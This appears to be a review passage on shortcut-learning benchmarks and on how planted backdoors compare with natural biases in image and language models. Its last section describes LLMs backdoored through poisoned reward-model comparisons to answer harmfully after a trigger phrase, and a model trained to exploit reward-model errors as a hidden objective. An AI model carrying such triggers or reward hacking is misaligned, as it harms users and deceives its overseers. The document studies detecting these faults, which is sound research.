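UrbanCars has two cues, so it can reveal effects that a benchmark with a single cue would miss. Li and colleagues used it to test Group DRO, a training method that gives more weight to the groups on which the network does worst. The method requires a group label for each example, so they varied which cues were labeled. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell below its level on the usual mix of pictures when one or both cues were misleading.

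| Cues with labels | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With labels for only the background, the network relied less on the background and more on the object. The reverse happened with labels for only the object. Similarly, Lamparth and colleagues found that a penalty on length made a language model more confident and less accurate.

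Worst-group accuracy would hide the problem. The worst group is normally one in which both cues mislead, and the repair with background labels raised accuracy there from about 28% to about 40%. This looks like an improvement unless you also check the pictures in which only the object misleads, so Li and colleagues report the three drops separately.

Some repair methods try to avoid needing labels by inspecting a network early in training, on the assumption that it learns the shortcut first. In UrbanCars, the network learned the background first and later relied more on the object. Methods that inspected it after one pass through the data therefore reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object, and those that inspected it after two passes had the opposite effect.

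Li and colleagues' own method trained a separate final layer on each kind of altered picture, such as cars with swapped backgrounds or objects. It reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It didn't need a label for each picture, but the researchers had to know both cues to swap them.

### Benchmarks that rank repairs differently

The repair method that does best on one benchmark often doesn't do well on others, which suggests that the benchmarks don't all measure the same ability. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found this by comparing published results. For example, a method called DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but the second lowest on NICO++, another image benchmark. Across methods, results on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

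Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

1. Ordinary training must do much worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is nothing to repair.
2. Different repair methods must get different scores.
3. The benchmark should rank methods much as other benchmarks do when the spurious correlation causes a similar amount of difficulty, and differently from the rest.

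For the third requirement they need to measure that difficulty. The strength of the correlation isn't enough, because a network can't exploit a colour cue if it sees only grey pictures. Instead they train one network in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on the smaller groups, then calculate

K = log [ P(correct labels in the worst group | reweighted network) / P(correct labels in the worst group | ordinary network) ]

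A large K means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. Bell and colleagues also tested this measure by deliberately changing the data. K rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds or replaced them with plain grey.

A benchmark based on the ImageNet backgrounds that Xiao and colleagues studied failed all three requirements. MultiNLI failed the third. Bell and colleagues regard this as a criticism of how researchers use MultiNLI, since its makers designed it for another purpose. Waterbirds met all three requirements and tied with Citybirds for the highest score on the third. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds for the study as a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. The two have the same K and nearly the same design, so their agreement may have raised both scores.

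Bell and colleagues suggest that engineers calculate K for their own data and choose the repair that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. They tested this rule on eight datasets against two simpler ones, which choose the method with the best average over either all benchmarks or only the valid ones. Their rule gave the best or joint best result on five of the eight datasets. The gains were mostly small, such as 86.7% instead of 84.8% on Waterbirds, and on one dataset the rule did 7.7 points worse than choosing by the average over valid benchmarks. The rule also requires group labels, so it can help engineers choose a repair only for a spurious feature that someone has already found.

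## How closely injected faults resemble natural biases

A method that reliably finds planted tags and trojans will help an engineer only if natural biases behave in much the same way. There is good reason to expect that they might, because a network learns from a feature and a label occurring together, whether an attacker, a researcher or a careless photographer paired them.

### A trigger as an ordinary feature

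Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a trigger from a feature that was already in the data. Many defences treat tampered examples as outliers, an idea from statistics. This works if we know how untampered data should look, for example that it follows a bell curve, but nobody has such a description of photographs.

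Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when a picture of something else contained a hat. Every altered picture still showed a cat, and a collector could have gathered a similar set by accident from owners who dress up their pets. The researchers' second example involved no tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball".

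The hat is the better example. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, so "tennis ball" isn't clearly the wrong label for a picture with one pasted onto it. The argument also rests on examples rather than a proof. It makes a good case that we can't infer anyone's intentions from the pictures and labels, much as no statistic can separate spurious features from core ones. But two features of the same kind can still differ greatly in how much they affect a network.

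### Feature strength

Khaddaj and colleagues measure that effect. They train many networks on random subsets of the data and look at the examples that contain a given feature. Let g(k) be the average score on such examples when exactly k training examples have the feature and the scored example is not among them. The score is the margin by which the network favours the example's given label. The feature's *strength* is the gain from one more training example:

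s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A few more pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improve a network's recognition of the breed, so the breed is a strong feature. More pictures with sky change very little. Strength also depends on k. If the score climbs steadily from −5 to 5 over the first 200 examples and then stays there, the strength is 0.05 for those 200 examples and zero afterwards.

To make detection possible, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature of its size. If p examples contain the trigger and each subset is a share α of the data, then for some δ > 0 and every other feature that p examples contain,

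s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_other(αp) + δ

Their justification is that a trigger must change the network's answers to be useful to an attacker. The score must therefore rise from low with no altered examples to high with all of them, so the trigger's strength must be large somewhere in between. This doesn't guarantee that the strength is large at αp, where the method measures it, or establish how strong the other features are.

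One of the eight tests ran into the first problem. The researchers planted triggers in CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 small networks for each test. In seven tests, the estimated strength separated altered pictures from unaltered ones with an AUC of at least 0.97, but in the eighth the AUC was 0.61. Each random half of the data in that test contained about 1,250 altered pictures, enough for the network to learn the trigger so well that more made no difference. With subsets of 30% of the data, the AUC rose to 0.99.

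The researchers also searched for the strongest feature without using knowledge of the trigger. The search ranked altered pictures above unaltered ones with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.96. After the researchers removed the top-ranked pictures (10% of the data, or 20% in one test), the retrained networks classified 83% to 85% of triggered pictures correctly, compared with 11% to 76% before. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

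This success is evidence against a close resemblance, because the search works only if the planted feature is stronger than the natural ones around it. Khaddaj and colleagues accept that the search would otherwise return a natural feature, and reply that the natural feature would then make the better trigger. That answer is reasonable for defending against attacks, but it means that the planted faults in these tests were unusually strong, so success on them may not predict success on natural faults.

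### Natural backdoors in published models

If triggers are ordinary features, some of the features a model learns in normal training should also work as triggers. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for these *natural backdoors* in 56 normally trained models published online. For each model, they optimised a change to the input, such as a small patch, until it pushed the model towards a chosen answer on many inputs. They counted a change only if it was no larger than the kind of injected trigger it imitated.

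The search found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the same wrong label for 94% of the 50,000 validation pictures. The injected patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. In film reviews, the word "tomatoes" reversed a classifier's prediction on 90% of the test examples. The effect may come from the name of the review site Rotten Tomatoes, but that is only a guess.

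Three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65 backdoors in the same models, but everything they found was a patch, while Tao and colleagues also searched for changes in style, overall colour and other properties. The lower counts therefore don't show that natural backdoors are subtler than injected ones. It is also doubtful whether some of the 315 backdoors are faults. One kind replaces about half of a picture with half of a picture from another class, which changed the model's answer 99.95% of the time on the CIFAR-10 models. Tao and colleagues require that a change leave a person's answer the same, but they approximate this with a limit on the size of the change, and a person might well be unsure how to label a picture that is half car and half aeroplane.

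### False alarms in clean models

Natural backdoors became a practical problem in TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, in which teams competed to tell tampered models from clean ones. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that among the second-round models, a scanner called ABS flagged 254 of the 276 with a planted patch, but also 218 of the 552 clean ones. The planted patches covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. When the researchers let the scanner look for patterns as large as the largest patch, it flagged more than 400 of the clean models.

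The patterns that caused these alarms often resembled the class they made the model predict. A patch of 25 × 25 pixels that looked like the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird, made an ordinary ImageNet network classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. In one clean model from the competition, two classes of road sign were blue octagons with different symbols, and the scanner's "trigger" looked like one of the symbols.

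Liu and colleagues use this resemblance to filter out false alarms. Their method finds the internal features that distinguish the two classes, and treats a pattern as natural if it consists largely of the same features. This cut false alarms from 218 to 19, but it also reduced the number of tampered models found from 254 to 198. In one tampered model it missed, the trigger was a red polygon, and one of the two classes happened to have a red border and the other a white one.

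The filter suits someone looking for attackers, but it could hide natural biases. A junco's beak and the watermark on ImageNet's cardboard cartons both help distinguish their class from others, though the beak is a core feature and the watermark is a spurious one. If the method's sample pictures included watermarked cartons, it would probably dismiss the watermark as natural. That classification would be correct, but an engineer who wants to find biases in the data would need to know about the watermark.

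#### Clean models that fooled several teams

In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) examined the clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in most rounds, and 1% to 3% in three others. The shares are much lower than ABS's false-alarm rate because they count only each team's best entry and exclude models that fewer than half of the teams misjudged.

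In some rounds, the misjudged models had more in common than chance would explain. They tended to have received more training to resist small deliberate changes to their inputs. This is a little surprising, since Liu and colleagues say that the organisers introduced such training in the third round to suppress natural triggers. In the fifth round, half of the misjudged models had been trained on a collection of grocery reviews, one of eleven available datasets. Reese and colleagues note that this dataset might create natural vulnerabilities or might just be different enough to confuse the detectors. Neither pattern appeared in every round, and the detectors correctly judged many models with the same settings.

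Reese and colleagues then searched for vulnerabilities directly. They optimised patches to change the answers of clean and tampered models that classified road signs in simulated scenes. In the tampered models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted fault. Among small patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong answer as the trigger.

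Once the researchers excluded such rediscoveries, patches worked about equally well on clean and tampered models. Apparently none of the remaining small patches on the signs worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. The content of a patch also mattered, since small patches of random noise rarely had a success rate as high as 10%.

Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack. This is fair for the competition, but the gap partly reflects the organisers' choice to design reliable triggers. The patch that Tao and colleagues found shows that the gap is also smaller in other settings. The results may differ because the TrojAI patches had to work in simulated scenes with rain and fog, on models that had often been trained to resist small changes.

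### Data bias or general fragility

These searches find patterns that change a network's answers, but those patterns may not come from a bias in the training data. An optimiser can often find small changes that fool a network and resemble nothing in the data.

Tao and colleagues think the dataset is an important cause. They optimised triggers to work on three CIFAR-10 networks, then tried them on other networks with different designs. Most worked more than 70% of the time, though one kind worked only about half the time on three of the other networks. Guessing would give 10%. A quirk of a single network would not carry over like this. But the networks had all learned the same task, and most had broadly similar designs, so they could share a weakness that doesn't correspond to any correlation in the data. Trying the triggers on networks trained on different pictures of the same ten classes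 would be a better test.

The patterns are mixed evidence that these weaknesses come from the training data. The junco's beak clearly comes from the training pictures. Slightly warping the picture worked only 32% of the time on the CIFAR-10 models, which Tao and colleagues attribute to such distortions not occurring in the real world. Yet they also found a pattern like raindrops or ripples that worked 89% of the time on average across 20 models, and it is hard to see how the networks would have learned to respond to it from the training data.

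People can check a pattern against the data if they can name it. If "tomatoes" appears mostly in negative reviews, and a classifier trained without that imbalance stops responding to the word, then the fault came from the data. Neuhaus and colleagues did something similar for ImageNet when they collected real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds. A ripple is much harder to count, and until someone does such a check, the 315 natural backdoors are better evidence that networks are easy to fool than that their datasets contain 315 biases.

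Another part of the TrojAI report starts from the data instead. Reese and colleagues adapted a network to classify satellite pictures by the type of site they showed. They then tested whether its error rate for one type changed with the hour, the month, the cloud cover or the longitude, none of which changes what the site is. For two groups of pictures of the same type, they calculated

z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

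where p and p′ are the error rates, n and n′ are the numbers of pictures, and p* is the error rate in both groups together. For military facilities, z was −14.3 when they compared pictures taken between 8 and 9 o'clock with the rest. It was −15.5 for a band of longitudes that includes much of the Middle East, where the network made fewer errors.

These scores measure how certain a difference is, not how large it is. Error rates of 40% and 30% would give a z of about 4.7 with 1,000 pictures in each group and 14.8 with 10,000. The researchers also reported the most extreme of many possible time windows and longitude bands. Bases in one region may look alike, and satellites may pass over them at similar hours, so the two scores could reflect the same difference. The analysis, which Reese and colleagues call exploratory, shows where errors are concentrated but not whether the network uses the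 hour or the longitude. It does cover biases that a search for patches would miss, such as those involving longitude, which can't be pasted onto a picture.

### Differences in degree

The natural biases described in earlier sections differ from most injected faults in several ways at once.

| Property | Injected faults | Natural biases |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Often decisive: the patches in the trojan-discovery benchmark worked 92–98% of the time | Often slight: a watermark raised the average probability of "carton" by 7.6 points |
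| Frequency | Chosen by the researchers, often with few or no exceptions | Varies: a feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures |
| Visibility | Usually one pattern that a person can see or name | From a lake to compression traces, the length of an answer or a writer's style |
| Number at once | Usually one or two, occasionally a dozen or more | Hundreds: one audit found 322 in ImageNet |
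| Entanglement with core features | Usually slight, because researchers add the feature separately | Often strong: "not" helps decide whether a sentence contradicts another |

A natural bias can be as predictive as any injected trigger. In the early COVID-19 collections, for example, the source of an X-ray completely revealed its label. Researchers can also inject weaker or less conspicuous faults.

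Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (*Natural Backdoor Datasets*, 2022) tried to make faults less conspicuous by using objects that were already in the pictures. They searched the image collections ImageNet and Open Images for objects that often appear beside other things, such as jeans, wheels and doormats. They relabeled pictures containing one of these objects as a class of their choice. Networks trained on the relabeled Open Images pictures predicted the chosen class for 68% of new pictures with the object, while networks trained without the relabeling never did. Accuracy on other pictures fell from 79% to 72%.

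"Natural backdoor" therefore means something different here than it does for Tao and colleagues. The objects are natural, but the correlation is as artificial as the one between forks and cicadas in the trojan-discovery benchmark. The 0% rate without relabeling shows only that jeans didn't push the networks towards an arbitrarily chosen class. Jeans may still have influenced them in other ways.

The experiment is more useful as a test of detection. Wenger and colleagues tried four defences developed for digitally added patterns. One identified the chosen class in 16% of the models. Two others found 4% and 10% of the relabeled pictures. The fourth found 65% of them, but removing what it flagged and retraining reduced the trigger's success by only 4% on average. A high detection rate on digitally added patterns is therefore a poor guide to how well a defence detects faults that consist of everyday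 objects, as many natural biases do.

#### Entanglement and repair

Entanglement matters most when repairing a network. Fine-pruning removes units that are mostly inactive on ordinary inputs, then trains the network a little more. It suits injected faults that occupy units the network doesn't otherwise need. Tao and colleagues found that fine-pruning did little to remove natural backdoors, and argue that these depend on features the network learned from normal data. Liu and colleagues also report that injected backdoors are easier to mitigate than natural ones.

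Retraining can weaken some natural backdoors. Tao and colleagues retrained one CIFAR-10 network on correctly labelled pictures with optimised patches added. The share of new patches that fooled the network fell from 95% to 27%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. But pictures made from halves of two classes still fooled the network every time, and changes in style, such as a photo filter, still worked 36% of the time, down from 48%. A repair that works on one planted patch could likewise leave most natural biases in place.

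The number of faults causes a similar problem. Khaddaj and colleagues search for the strongest feature, which makes sense when there is only one trigger. ImageNet has hundreds of harmful features, so removing the strongest would leave the rest. Removing one can also make a network rely more on another, as happened with the backgrounds and objects in UrbanCars.

### Implanted behaviours in language models

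In language models, an implanted behaviour can be harder to find than a natural one. Reese and colleagues studied a version of Llama 2 that gives harmful answers when the prompt ends with the botanical name of a certain houseplant. Its makers had tampered with human comparisons of answers so that the reward model learned to favour harmful answers after that name, and the language model then learned the same preference. Reese and colleagues also studied versions of Gemma 2 that become condescending when the prompt contains a particular ordinary word.

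Without the trigger, such a model behaves normally, so ordinary testing won't reveal the problem. According to the programme's final report, traditional trigger searches are infeasible for large language models because there are so many possible texts. A natural preference for long or agreeable answers has no trigger and slightly affects the responses to many ordinary prompts, so a tester can detect it by comparing averages, as Singhal and colleagues did for length. The difficult part is working out how much of the preference is a fault.

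In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) implanted a fault closer to a natural bias. They taught a language model about a list of invented errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors on the list that this training had not rewarded. Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. The three with access to its internals and training data identified its hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

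Like natural reward-model biases, this fault has no single trigger and shows up in many small habits. But the model had learned about the invented errors from texts that described them, and a team with the training data could find those texts. WebGPT's comparisons contain no text explaining that raters tend to prefer longer answers. The successful audits are therefore good evidence that people can trace strange behaviour to its cause when the cause is written down in the data, but weaker evidence that they can do so when a bias exists only as a statistical tendency across thousands of choices.

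A direct comparison would give the same auditors both implanted and natural behaviours and count how many of each they found. There is little research on natural behaviours, and Reese and colleagues found very few studies of natural trojans in language models. The comparison could also include only natural biases that somebody had already discovered. It would leave out the ones that are hardest to find, making natural biases look easier to detect than they are.
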